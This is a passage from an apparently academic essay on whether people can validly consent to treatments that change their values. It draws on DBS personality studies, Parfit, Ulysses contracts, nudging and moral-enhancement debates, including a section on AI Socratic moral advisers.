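Very few patients have to choose between moving and thinking clearly. Someone considering DBS for Parkinson's disease is more likely to worry about losing her sense of humour or becoming less kind. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked patients at the Cleveland Clinic before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients most often chose traits connected with positive emotion, such as humour, friendliness and optimism. The patients and their care partners, mostly spouses, then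 rated how strongly the patient showed each trait before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it.

Among the 49 pairs who completed the study, the average ratings given by both patients and partners rose. The researchers counted a change in an individual patient as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation between the first rating and the one at six months. By the patients' own ratings, 27 of the 49 had at least one such change. Of these, 23 had a total of 38 increases, and the other 4 had a total of 5 decreases. The partners' ratings showed 37 increases and 5 decreases.

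This study is especially relevant to consent because it measures change against what patients cared about beforehand. By that measure, most patients kept what they valued or showed more of it. But 4 patients out of 49 is about 8%, and with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The study also had no comparison group, and it could easily miss new values. A man who feared losing his patience might keep it and still lose interest in his church.

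Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found less favourable changes. They asked 32 Parkinson's patients and their close relatives to look back and say whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began. Seventeen of the patients had DBS, and the other 15 had pumps that delivered levodopa into the intestine. Among the DBS patients, 12 said they had become less extraverted and 11 said they had become more neurotic, which means more anxious and emotionally unstable. Fourteen of their relatives also reported an increase in neuroticism. Patients tended to think they had become more agreeable, while their relatives tended to think they had become less agreeable.

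These results are weaker evidence than those from Cleveland. The DBS patients had to remember what they were like a median of four years earlier, and a shift in a single characteristic could be enough to classify a whole trait as increased or decreased. The patients with pumps also reported becoming less conscientious and more neurotic, although they had no electrodes in their brains. Progression of the disease might explain much of this, and doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine medication after DBS, which might make them less outgoing.

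Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, compared 23 patients who had both DBS and medication with 23 who had medication alone. The two groups clearly differed on only one of five major personality traits, extraversion, with average scores of 23.0 and 27.6. However, the DBS group had been ill for about twice as long, and the researchers tested everyone only once, so they could not tell whether stimulation caused the difference.

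In interviews, patients describe experiences that rating scales can miss. Richter quotes Parkinson's patients who said after DBS that they felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll". Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) write in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* that patients often find it hard to tell whether their improved self is authentic or a product of the device. Sremic and colleagues report that others say DBS has restored the person they were before the illness. A handful of interviews cannot show how common these feelings are.

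Some ethicists believe that their field has exaggerated the danger. Shaw and colleagues reviewed 77 publications on the ethics of brain stimulation, and only two were original articles with quantitative data. They report the criticism that influential papers kept citing the same few studies and mistook patients' struggles to fit back into their families and jobs for altered personality. Merner and colleagues quote one of the early research teams, which had explicitly attributed patients' problems to reintegration, not to a direct change in personality. For example, a couple who have organised their marriage around an illness may find it hard to live together once the illness improves.

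The critics seem right that harmful changes are less common than the literature once suggested. But their explanation is less reassuring about consent. If a woman who can suddenly walk again loses interest in her marriage, the treatment has still changed what she cares about, even if the stimulation did not directly alter her feelings. Doctors should tell patients about this possibility before treatment, along with the evidence that most patients do not lose the traits they value.

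### When the new outlook is the aim

A change of outlook is normally a side effect when DBS is used for Parkinson's disease, but in psychiatry it can be the purpose of the treatment. American regulators have approved DBS for only one psychiatric condition, obsessive-compulsive disorder, and did so under a special exemption. Researchers are also testing it for depression, anorexia and addiction. Glannon mentions a study in which 12 of 20 people with severe depression improved significantly. Some researchers have proposed DBS as a treatment for abnormal moral behaviour, which would make it a form of moral bioenhancement.

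Leentjens and colleagues argue that psychiatric DBS raises the same ethical issues as psychotherapy and medication. They are largely right about the aim of treatment, since people also take antidepressants to see their lives differently. A severely depressed patient who wants that change and expects to be glad of it afterwards is in much the same position as Ben, the depressed atheist considering psychedelic therapy.

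Anorexia is a harder case because some patients value the condition that doctors are trying to treat. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues imagine Betty, who consents to DBS for severe anorexia and begins to eat better. She then becomes reluctant to continue because she sees anorexia as part of her identity. She wants to go back, even though a treatment that changes values might be expected to make the patient approve of it. If she is competent, the reversibility that Pugh praises lets her return to a dangerous illness. Her earlier consent allowed the doctors to start the stimulation, but it's much less clear that it allows them to continue against her wishes.

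Other people may also see the result differently from the patient. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who was pleased that DBS had made her feel more "normal", while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. They may have noticed something she had missed, or they may have preferred her old opinions. Their concern is a good reason to ask her about the change, but not a good reason to overrule her.

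Switching off the stimulator and asking her again might help, but Meier and D'Sa caution that this is less suitable for psychiatric patients. Switching it off could cause extreme distress or make a patient dangerous to herself or others, and depression has reportedly returned when doctors turned the device off. A safer precaution is to ask patients before surgery what they most want to keep, as Merner and colleagues did, and to write down their reasons. The patient could consult this record later, though she would read it with her new outlook.

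## Binding the later self and relying on its approval

A patient about to have electrodes implanted could write down what she wants to keep and ask her doctors to follow that record even if she later tells them to ignore it. Parfit's Russian nobleman makes a similar request because he knows his socialist ideals may fade.

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit has the young man take two precautions. He signs a legal document that will automatically give the land he inherits to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, so he makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man making the request as only a later self of the husband to whom she made the promise. Years later, he asks her to revoke the document.

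Normally the nobleman could release his wife from her promise. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport and you decide to take the train, your friend no longer has to drive you. Parfit allows an exception for clouded judgement, so a smoker who made you promise never to give him cigarettes cannot cancel the promise by begging for a cigarette. But the middle-aged nobleman is thinking clearly and has simply stopped being a socialist.

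Parfit's explanation draws on his view that being the same person over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Once they are weak enough, it can be more accurate to speak of two successive selves. The wife made her promise to a young man who in this sense no longer exists, so nobody can release her, just as nobody can release you from a promise to someone who has died. She may feel she has obligations to two different people.

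In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) turns this reasoning against Parfit, who also finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged man is too different from the young one to release his wife from the promise, then the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps she no longer has to keep the promise, and that her marriage vows may have lapsed because her husband has in effect died.

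Beck's objection is even stronger in medicine, where the earlier self would be giving up control of the later self's body. If Anna is still the same patient after she takes the compassion pill, she can withdraw her consent as any patient can. If the pill has changed her too much for her to withdraw it, it has also changed her too much for the earlier Anna to have consented on her behalf.

Pettigrew considers another basis for the earlier self's authority in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023). If someone worked for decades to build up an estate for her family, her later self may owe it to her earlier self not to leave the money to a charity she has just heard of. This argument would not give the nobleman authority over his later self, because he has made no sacrifice for the land he will inherit. It also does not clearly apply to a lifelong atheist who writes that he wants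 no priest at his deathbed and then asks for one. Pettigrew accepts that dementia can make people's beliefs about the consequences of their choices less reliable, but he doubts that it makes their desires less legitimate. Carers can therefore help people judge those consequences, but should be very slow to impose values the person no longer expresses.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast and keep him there however much he begs. Someone with bipolar disorder can make a similar arrangement by telling her doctors to treat her in hospital the next time she becomes manic, even if she refuses. Dutch law has provided for such arrangements since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle,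 van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of the disorder. Such contracts seemed a good idea to 77% of them, but not to 10%. Of the 463 supporters whose reasons the researchers analysed, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One remembered having very different views while detained, but wanted doctors to act on those held when well.

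The survey may overstate support, because only about 6% of the people on the mailing list took part and the question began with the statement that some people think the contracts are a good idea. But 36% of the supporters who gave reasons had already been detained in hospital at least once, so they had some idea what they were agreeing to. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 defended the thinking they do when unwell.

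Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an everyday example that helps explain why these contracts appeal to people. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media. Five minutes later he wants to stay for half an hour, and by 1:31 he wishes he had stopped after five minutes. His earlier and later selves agree, and only the one in between wants to stay longer. Mania often follows the same pattern, since the patient usually recovers and can then say whether the doctors did the right thing. Anna's pill is permanent, so no later self with her old values will be able to judge what the doctors did.

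Pettigrew also points out that binding a later self takes away an option it wants, and so may reduce its autonomy. The person as a whole might still be autonomous if she has planned a life that she will mostly endorse. He leaves open whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. With mania, it is natural to consider the whole person, who is well for most of her life. But considering Anna's life as a whole would not help, because she might spend half of it on each side.

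Ulysses contracts are harder to defend when the patient remains competent. Some people with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and rapidly changing emotions, don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses, so they will enter hospital only if doctors detain them. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue that doctors should refuse. These patients can usually make their own decisions even in a crisis, and there is little evidence that detention helps them. People also change their minds, and Lundahl and her colleagues warn that a competent patient could become "a prisoner of her previous self", even if some people would say that the contract expresses what she really wants.

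They accept that the contracts may suit mania, in which patients can lose the ability to decide. This seems the right limit. It would allow a contract like the one the Dutch patient in effect made when he chose to live on a psychiatric ward, but not one that forced Anna to keep taking a pill while she was competent and wanted to stop.

A practical problem remains, because a contract helps most if doctors act early in an episode, when the patient may still be competent. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* calls for pilot projects with capacity assessments and independent review.

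### Withdrawing consent after the change

Patients can normally withdraw their consent to a treatment at any time. This protects them from their own mistakes. A woman whose tablets make her sick, for example, can stop taking them. But the right to withdraw protects her only if she wants to stop when the treatment goes wrong by the standards she had when she agreed to it.

Suppose Anna has a version of the pill that she must take every day. She tells her doctor that she will stop if she starts neglecting her parents. Six months later she visits them half as often, but this no longer troubles her much. She is free to stop taking the pill but no longer wants to. Her doctor cannot infer from her continued use that the treatment is going as she originally hoped.

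The change can also make a person want to withdraw her earlier consent. A patient who has come to feel that her brain implant is part of her may refuse the removal she agreed to. Even if the implant changed her mind, doctors shouldn't operate on a competent patient who objects. If they could ignore any refusal that a treatment had influenced, the patients whose values had changed most would have the least protection.

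Anna might try to protect her original condition with a Ulysses contract requiring the doctor to stop the pills if she neglected her parents, even if she objected by then. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients cannot revoke such contracts in the circumstances they wrote them for. This one would let Anna's earlier self overrule a competent later self, although ending a prescription is less intrusive than forcing someone to take a drug. She could instead agree that the prescription will end after six months unless she renews it after several weeks without the pills. She would then make the final decision with her old outlook, so the arrangement would not be neutral, but she would know this before she started.

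### Asking the later self

Perhaps Anna's doctor could justify the pill by pointing out that she will be glad she took it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a similar test for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, such as listing the healthiest food first on a menu, without removing any options. They say that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves", and the usual version of the test relies on people's judgment after the nudge.

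L. A. Paul and Sunstein have since objected that a nudge can produce the judgement that is supposed to justify it. In Pettigrew's example, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to manipulate a happily child-free man into adopting. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad even when he learns what the government did. The nudge passes the test of later approval, although it seems plainly wrong. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose.

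In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein had already described a less dramatic version of the problem. He imagines Mary, whose default health plan is cheap but has limited coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive plan that covers more, and she likes that one just as much.

Anna's choice has the same structure. Suppose she has a twin, Clara, who shares her values, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to take the pill. Anna takes it and Clara doesn't. Ten years later, using the ratings from earlier, they see their lives like this:

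| | Life with the pill | Life without it | Verdict on her own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who took it | 90 | 20 | Glad |
| Clara, who did not | 40 | 60 | Glad |

If both coins had landed the other way, both women would still be glad. A doctor who had rigged the coins could expect thanks from both. Their approval depends on who took the pill, so it cannot show which woman made the better choice. Anna prefers her result by 70 points and Clara hers by only 20, but choosing the larger margin would favour whichever drug produced the most enthusiasm, even if that were the contentment pill Anna found repellent.

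Sunstein replies that the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike, and that choosing among the rest requires a separate inquiry into people's welfare. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that people's approval is stable. He discusses another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasises the benefits. If Thomas reads about the risks shortly before surgery, he may wish he had refused.

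### Pettigrew's test

An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the change. This would rule out manipulating the child-free man into adopting, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that it is not enough. He imagines someone who rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. Becoming a parent would lower these ratings to 12 and 8. Before the change, this person would want to adopt, and afterwards they would be glad they had, but only because they would then rate life without children even lower. They would still have exchanged a life they rated at 120 for one they rate at 12.

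Pettigrew therefore keeps both questions but answers them with a weighted average of the ratings of the person's different selves. If the man gives three-quarters of the weight to his present self, adopting scores:

0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99

This is below 120, so nobody should nudge him towards adoption.

The result is more surprising for a man who is happily child-free. In Pettigrew's example, the man rates life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 if he adopted. With the same weights, which give his later self a quarter of the total, adopting scores 38, and he would also favour it afterwards. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him, although he began by calling a nudge of this kind illegitimate. Pettigrew can say that the nudge serves the man's own ends, because those weights give him good reason to adopt. But this defence would fail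 if the man would rate parenthood at less than 24 after adopting.

For Anna, the same weights give the pill a score of 52.5 beforehand, compared with 60 for refusing, so nobody should nudge her to take it. With equal weights, the pill scores 65 and the nudge would be acceptable. Pettigrew admits that a government would find it hard to discover people's weights, and that many people have never settled on any.

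Many philosophers think that people are autonomous if they endorse their own preferences on reflection, but Pettigrew asks when they must endorse them. If endorsing them while they hold them is enough, the manipulated father is autonomous, and so is an addict who approves of his addiction. If people must have endorsed them beforehand, many who change profoundly are not autonomous afterwards. Pettigrew offers no solution, but he suggests that the nudge may instead be wrong because governments should not shape their citizens' ends. He compares it to party propaganda in schools. His suggestion is persuasive, and it explains why someone's later thanks may not excuse the people who changed him.

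### What approval and regret can show

Anna's approval is good evidence that the pill helped her only if she would probably have disapproved had it harmed her. Suppose a drug that changes people's values helps 100 patients and harms another 100, by whatever standard is correct. Of those it helps, 98 are glad they took it, but so are 90 of those it harms, because they now judge by different standards. Among the 188 glad patients, 52% benefited, barely more than the 50% among all patients. Of the 12 who regret it, 10 (83%) were harmed. Regret is much stronger evidence here because it occurs despite a change that tends to produce approval.

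Approval is still evidence against some bad outcomes. If Anna is glad, she is probably not longing for her old life, and if nearly every patient is glad, the doctor can tell the next patient that few people regret the treatment. Approval is more informative when the intervention is no longer influencing the patient, as when someone who has recovered from mania thanks the doctors who detained her.

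However, people can be sincerely glad about a choice they had good reason not to make. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and won't wish she had waited, because waiting would have given her a different child. But that love would be no reason to conceive now.

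Regret can be misleading too. A manic patient's anger at being in hospital is weak evidence against admitting her if the mania is causing the anger, and a drug that lowers people's mood might make them regret almost anything. Even well-founded regret does not show that the original consent was invalid. If Anna knew she might lose interest in her work and accepted the risk, her later unhappiness is a reason to help her stop the treatment and to warn future patients. But if her doctor knew of the risk and did not mention it, she has a complaint about the consent itself, even if she is glad she had the treatment.

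## Whether bypassing a person's reasoning defeats their consent

If a friend had persuaded Anna to care more about strangers, she could say which argument convinced her, and she could change her mind if someone showed that it was a bad one. She can't do this with the compassion pill, because it changes her values without an argument. Some philosophers think this is a problem however she feels about the result, because by consenting to the pill she agrees to leave her own reasoning out of the change.

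### Two ways to make someone less hostile

A direct moral enhancement changes a person's moral motives or behaviour by acting on feelings or the brain, without engaging the person's reasoning. For example, a drug might dampen the hostility that a manager called Mark feels towards his junior colleagues. Mark would shout less whether or not he saw anything wrong with shouting. An indirect moral enhancement improves the way a person reasons about moral questions and leaves the conclusions to them. A trainer might point out that Mark reprimanded a junior colleague for arriving late but excused a friend who did the same. Mark would have to explain the difference or revise one of his judgements, and he might decide to reprimand his friend as well.

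Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes direct from indirect enhancement by the enhancer's aim. Direct enhancement is meant to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right, while indirect enhancement is meant to make people better at finding the right answer, whatever it is. Classifying enhancements by aim usually gives the same result as classifying them by method. But a pill that improved Mark's logic would be indirect by Schaefer's test, although it acts on the brain, and reasoning exercises would be direct if someone had chosen them only because they turn people into altruists.

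Schaefer prefers indirect moral enhancement for reasons he takes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Enhancers can be wrong about morality, and a society that has removed dissent has no way to discover the mistake. He also thinks it valuable for people to work out moral questions themselves and to hold moral views that do not simply reproduce somebody else's will. Teaching people to spot contradictions, understand moral concepts and resist bias would mostly avoid these problems. However, evaluators could check only whether people reasoned better, and would have to rely on their own moral views to judge whether the teaching had made people morally better.

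These arguments are strong against changing a whole population but much weaker against Anna's pill, because one woman's decision does not end moral debate and nobody imposes the change on her. Schaefer himself would let people use direct methods on themselves to bring their inclinations into line with their considered judgements. On his view, Mark could take the drug if he already thought his hostility was wrong.

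### Anna as a passive recipient

One objection that applies to a single patient is based on how much she contributes to the change. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?*, distinguish active interventions, which work only through the person's own psychological effort, from passive ones, which produce their effects by themselves. A patient in cognitive behavioural therapy for anger has to practise new ways of thinking from day to day. She may be glad that she gets into less trouble, or feel that she is losing her spontaneity, and she can keep some changes, reject others, or stop the therapy. By contrast, deep brain stimulation stops a tremor without any effort from the patient. Neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to alter it, falls somewhere in between.

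Focquaert and Schermer think passive interventions can be acceptable if the person consents and has counselling before and after. Lara (2021) is more critical. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, he argues that autonomy requires people to reflect on their values and identify with them, and that even a person who consents to a direct intervention becomes a "passive recipient" of the result.

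He argues that people shape their values partly by considering changes as they happen, accepting some and resisting others. A drug that acts on attitudes changes them without this process. Anna consents before the change, so her consent cannot replace the judgements she would have made along the way. He concludes that she has no part in forming the values she will live by, even though she chose to let the drug form them.

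This identifies a real loss, but it does not yet show that her consent is invalid. Lara concludes that such drugs erode autonomy and so should not be called moral enhancement, which is different from saying that the doctor would wrong Anna by giving her one. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot reason, yet she can validly consent to it beforehand. Unlike Anna, however, she expects to wake up with the values she had before.

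The natural reply to Lara is that Anna used her reasoning when she decided to take the pill. Harris, who opposes direct enhancement, reasons similarly about one of Douglas's examples, in which a man who feels too little sympathy for the world's poor sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and his sympathy grows. Harris accepts this because the man chose the method deliberately, for reasons that remain available to him. Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that someone who chooses a drug can meet the same condition. Harris therefore needs some other reason to accept the television and reject the drug.

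Lara could answer that reasoning once is not enough. But Simon Gaus (2015), in a comment on Focquaert and Schermer's article, asks why one irreversible decision should be less autonomous than a series of decisions with the same result, if the person is equally well informed. He suggests the single decision might even be more autonomous, because the changes she is deciding on have not influenced it. Anna would lose this advantage if she raised her dose a little each month.

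Gaus's condition about information matters, though. A person can learn from a gradual change what she is getting into. Gaus doubts that people learn this way much in moral education, where the later effects are often quite unlike the earlier ones, but they might well do so with a drug that does more of the same thing at each dose.

The reply therefore shows that Anna's reasoning was not bypassed altogether, but a smaller problem remains. She may have excellent reasons to care more about strangers, but the drug determines which strangers will move her and by how much. If an argument had persuaded her that distance makes no moral difference, it would also have given her a reason to care about people whose suffering never appears on television, whereas the drug might make her care only about the people she sees.

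### Emotions that obstruct reasoning

An emotion can sometimes prevent a person from responding to reasons. Harris argued that racial aversion is unlike a fear of spiders, because it probably rests on false beliefs, and that the obvious remedy is education. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, replies that a treatment does not have to correct the cause of a problem. Painkillers relieve pain without removing its source, and gradual exposure can reduce a fear of spiders without correcting false beliefs about which ones are poisonous. He also cites psychological research in which people's automatic negative reactions to another race were unrelated to whether they believed racial stereotypes. Correcting the beliefs might therefore leave the reactions in place.

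Douglas's main example is James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that emotional responses from his childhood still incline him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and on reflection he wants to be rid of this bias. A drug that weakened those responses would work without persuading him of anything, but the facts of each case would then have more influence on his sentences. So an intervention can bypass a person's reasoning when it acts and still leave him better able to reason afterwards.

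This seems a convincing answer to the claim that direct interventions always suppress reasoning. Lara partly accepts it, and objects mainly that no technology in the near future will adjust emotions finely enough. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, are more hopeful. They cite an experiment in which propranolol, a common drug for high blood pressure, reduced implicit racial bias. But a better score on a bias test does not show that a judge would pass fairer sentences.

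Anna's case is less like James's. Douglas contrasts weakening a bias with giving someone a powerful new desire to donate to charity, which might restrict her freedom instead of increasing it. Anna's pill would help her respond to reasons only if something were now stopping her from seeing how much strangers matter. Savulescu and colleagues describe such a case, in which Sarah, a lawyer, would rather spend an hour in a bar than give it to clients who cannot pay. She takes a drug that makes her imagine their situation vividly, sees that they are confused, stigmatised and unable to afford justice, and decides to help. Savulescu and colleagues compare the drug to "moral spectacles" and to a good novel, and say that Sarah's deliberation remains intact.

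Schaefer would disagree, because he counts emotions and intuitions among the inputs to reasoning. If someone changes those inputs, Sarah may reach a different conclusion even though she reasons exactly as before. Whether the drug works like spectacles depends on how she responds to new facts. Suppose she finds out that one client is rich and has lied to her. If her sympathy fades, the drug has probably helped her notice people's needs. If she feels just as sorry for him, it has only made everyone look pitiable.

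Emotions can also be right when reasoning is wrong. Schaefer discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck regards this as weakness, and if a drug had cured it, he would have sent Jim back to slavery. Schaefer thinks such cases are unusual, and he may be right. But Huck could have consented for the same reason as James, since each believes that a feeling is stopping him from doing what he should. Their consent might be equally valid, even though the change would be an improvement in James's case and a disaster in Huck's.

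### Whether the means matter in themselves

Under the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, people should treat interventions inside and outside the head alike unless there is an ethically relevant difference between them. Pugh states a stronger version, in which people should ignore the kind of intervention and weigh its benefits and drawbacks, broadly understood. Lara can accept Levy's version and answer that bypassing someone's reasoning is a relevant difference, but under Pugh's version he would have to show that it is a drawback for the person.

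Either version of the principle is a problem for anyone who objects to drugs but accepts other methods that bypass reasoning. Pugh describes a naval detention unit that painted its holding cells a shade of pink that studies had suggested was calming. Violent confrontations reportedly became less common. Nobody had persuaded the prisoners that violence was wrong, so if a calming drug is objectionable because it bypasses their reasoning, the paint should be objectionable too.

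The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel do see a relevant difference. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), they argue that people have most control over influences that reach them through the senses, whereas a direct intervention changes the mind by bypassing the person's own internal processes. Focquaert and Schermer report that Bublitz and Merkel conclude that people have a right to mental self-determination, which limits how others may change their mental states. Focquaert and Schermer connect this with the respect for mental integrity that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. A prisoner who sees a pink wall can at least decide to ignore it, which he cannot do with a sedative in his food.

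However, he can ignore the wall only if he knows what it is for. In another comment on Focquaert and Schermer's article, the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw (2015) gives further examples of influences that work through the mind without offering reasons, including hypnosis, subliminal messages, and a dummy pill that someone takes because she has been deceived into thinking it strengthens self-control. Focquaert and Schermer agree that subliminal messages are completely passive. Whether an influence acts on the brain or through the senses is therefore only a rough guide to how much control a person has.

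The dispute over parity also matters less when the person has agreed. Bublitz and Merkel accept that informed consent can justify direct interventions, within limits. The law protects people more strictly from surgery than from a tap on the shoulder, yet patients can consent to surgery. Similarly, stronger legal protection for the mind would make it more important to ask Anna's permission first, but would not by itself prevent her from consenting.

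### AI advisers and Socratic questioners

Lara proposes to avoid the problem by using artificial intelligence to help people reason. He calls his design SocrAI, and compares it with three earlier kinds of aid:

| Aid | What the system does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics machine | Makes the decision, or corrects the user's decision | Obeys |
| Nudging companion | Steers the user towards particular values or habits | Goes along or resists |
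| Adviser | Works out what the user's stated values recommend | Ranks the values, then accepts or rejects the advice |
| Socratic questioner (SocrAI) | Questions the user's definitions, evidence and logic | Proposes an answer, then defends or revises it |

Suppose Anna tells an adviser that she currently gives her own good a weight of 0.7 and the good of strangers a weight of 0.3. It would recommend the comfortable job over the charitable one. That advice would follow her values, but it would not help her decide whether the weights were right. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who proposed an adviser of this kind, admitted that it might encourage deference more than deep reflection. *Rage against the authority machines* holds that merely conforming to advice cannot make someone a better moral agent. But an adviser that did not change Anna's values would not raise the problem of consent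 to new ones.

SocrAI would ask Anna where the 0.3 came from. Does she think a stranger's pain is less bad than her mother's, or that she has special duties to her mother? Would she accept the same weights from a stranger who was deciding whether to help her? She might keep her view and defend it better, or change it and be able to say why. When Lara proposed SocrAI, he thought virtual assistants were still too slow and clumsy at conversation. Language models now converse fluently, so the more important question is whether Anna's reasons would determine the view she ends up with.

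Dialogue does not guarantee this. Most people have many inconsistencies, so the system would have to choose which to raise. Asking Anna only about strangers she had ignored might make her more generous, while asking only about evenings when she had left her parents alone might make her less so. The selection would push her in one direction even if every question were fair.

She might also give way because she trusted the machine. Lara expects people to find SocrAI more motivating than a human teacher, partly because they think machines are more reliable. He counts this as an advantage, but it is awkward for his proposal, because a user who changes her mind for this reason is deferring to SocrAI much as she would to an adviser.

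SocrAI is also less neutral than Lara suggests. He wants it to avoid substantive moral principles and insist only on good reasoning, but he also says moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Many people would agree, and the standard may leave room for special duties to one's family. But Anna is trying to decide how much weight to give strangers, and this standard already favours some answers over others.

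Lara suggests that the assistant should have no human or animal form and should not imitate the user's emotions, and that users should be able to pause it and ask where a claim comes from. These precautions would help, but they would not show whether users were changing their minds because of the arguments. Researchers could test this by having the system defend some conclusions with good arguments and others with equally fluent bad ones. If users changed their minds just as often in both cases, they would be responding to fluency rather than to the quality of the arguments, and the dialogue would be more like the pill than it seemed.

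### Awareness, stopping and sensitivity to reasons

If conversations can bypass reasoning and drugs can assist it, consent should depend on more specific features of an intervention than whether it is a conversation or a drug. Shaw separates three that are easy to confuse: how suddenly the change happens, whether the person can reject it, and whether she rationally endorses it. Suddenness seems to matter least. A weekly injection could gradually make someone more empathetic without giving her any reason to change. A reckless driver might change at once after visiting a hospital ward full of crash victims, and nobody would think he had lost his autonomy.

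Awareness matters more, because a person cannot decide whether to continue with a change she has not noticed. Focquaert and Schermer note that, while his stimulator was on, the Dutch patient denied that his personality had changed. They recommend warning patients about hidden changes and helping them see what others have noticed. Gaus adds that people can remember how they used to act, so even a patient whose whole outlook had changed could find evidence of the change in her memories.

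The ability to resist or stop is more complicated, because someone who follows a sound argument to an unwelcome conclusion cannot just refuse to believe it. A businessman who realises that a profitable deal is dishonest may wish he had never thought about it. Shaw does not think being unable to refuse the belief makes him less autonomous, because he could have resisted the argument if he had found it unconvincing. Anna cannot resist a drug in this way, so she needs a different safeguard, such as a dose that wears off. But, like the right to withdraw, this protects her only if she still wants to use it.

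Shaw concludes that a direct intervention respects a person's autonomy only if she can reflect on it before and after, consents beforehand and endorses it later. Since the pill may produce Anna's endorsement, it is more useful to ask whether her new concern for strangers responds to reasons. She agreed to become more compassionate, and a compassionate person who sees a man crying in the street normally stops worrying when she learns that he is an actor rehearsing. If the pill left Anna just as distressed after she found out, it would have given her something closer to a compulsion. Her consent would not cover that unless the doctor had warned her it might happen.

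## The freedom to do wrong

If the pill made Anna unable to walk past anyone in tears, it would take away an option she has now. She might never miss it, but John Harris thinks the ability to do wrong is precious even to people who do not use it. He calls it the freedom to fall, after a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". On Harris's reading, God could have made falling impossible only by taking away people's freedom.

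### Harris's argument

Harris argues more through Milton and the novelist William Golding than in explicit steps, but the steps seem to be these:

1. A person is autonomous and virtuous in doing right only if she could have chosen to do wrong.
2. She has that choice because knowing what is good does not make her do it.
3. A drug or device that acts directly on her motives, without improving her understanding, would make her do what is good and so remove the choice.
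4. She would then behave better without being autonomous or virtuous.
5. A real moral improvement has to leave her capable of both.
6. So the drug or device would not improve her morally.

Suppose Anna knows she ought to visit a lonely neighbour but would rather watch a film. Harris calls the space between knowing the good and doing it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". People often fail to do what they know is good, partly through weakness of will and partly because they have many purposes besides being good. If Anna does go, Harris would count her visit as virtuous because she could have stayed at home, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". Education and the law give people reasons not to do wrong but leave them able to do it, so Harris does not object to either, or to drugs that improve thinking in general.

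This argument differs from the complaint that drugs bypass reasoning, because it would apply even if Anna had excellent reasons for taking the pill. Diéguez and Véliz (2017), in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, report that Harris later put more weight on that complaint and accepted that some forms of moral bioenhancement would leave room for freedom. He was right to accept this, because the third premise is false of every drug now available. Volunteers on citalopram demanded more money to cause a stranger pain, but they still accepted money to do it. Similarly, a drug that made Anna visit her neighbour on four evenings out of five, instead of two, would still leave her able to stay at home on any given evening.

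### Persson and Savulescu's dilemma

Persson and Savulescu have a more ambitious reply, meant to work however powerful the drug is. It starts from a disagreement about free will. Some philosophers think a person can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything she does, while others think she is free only if those causes leave her choice open.

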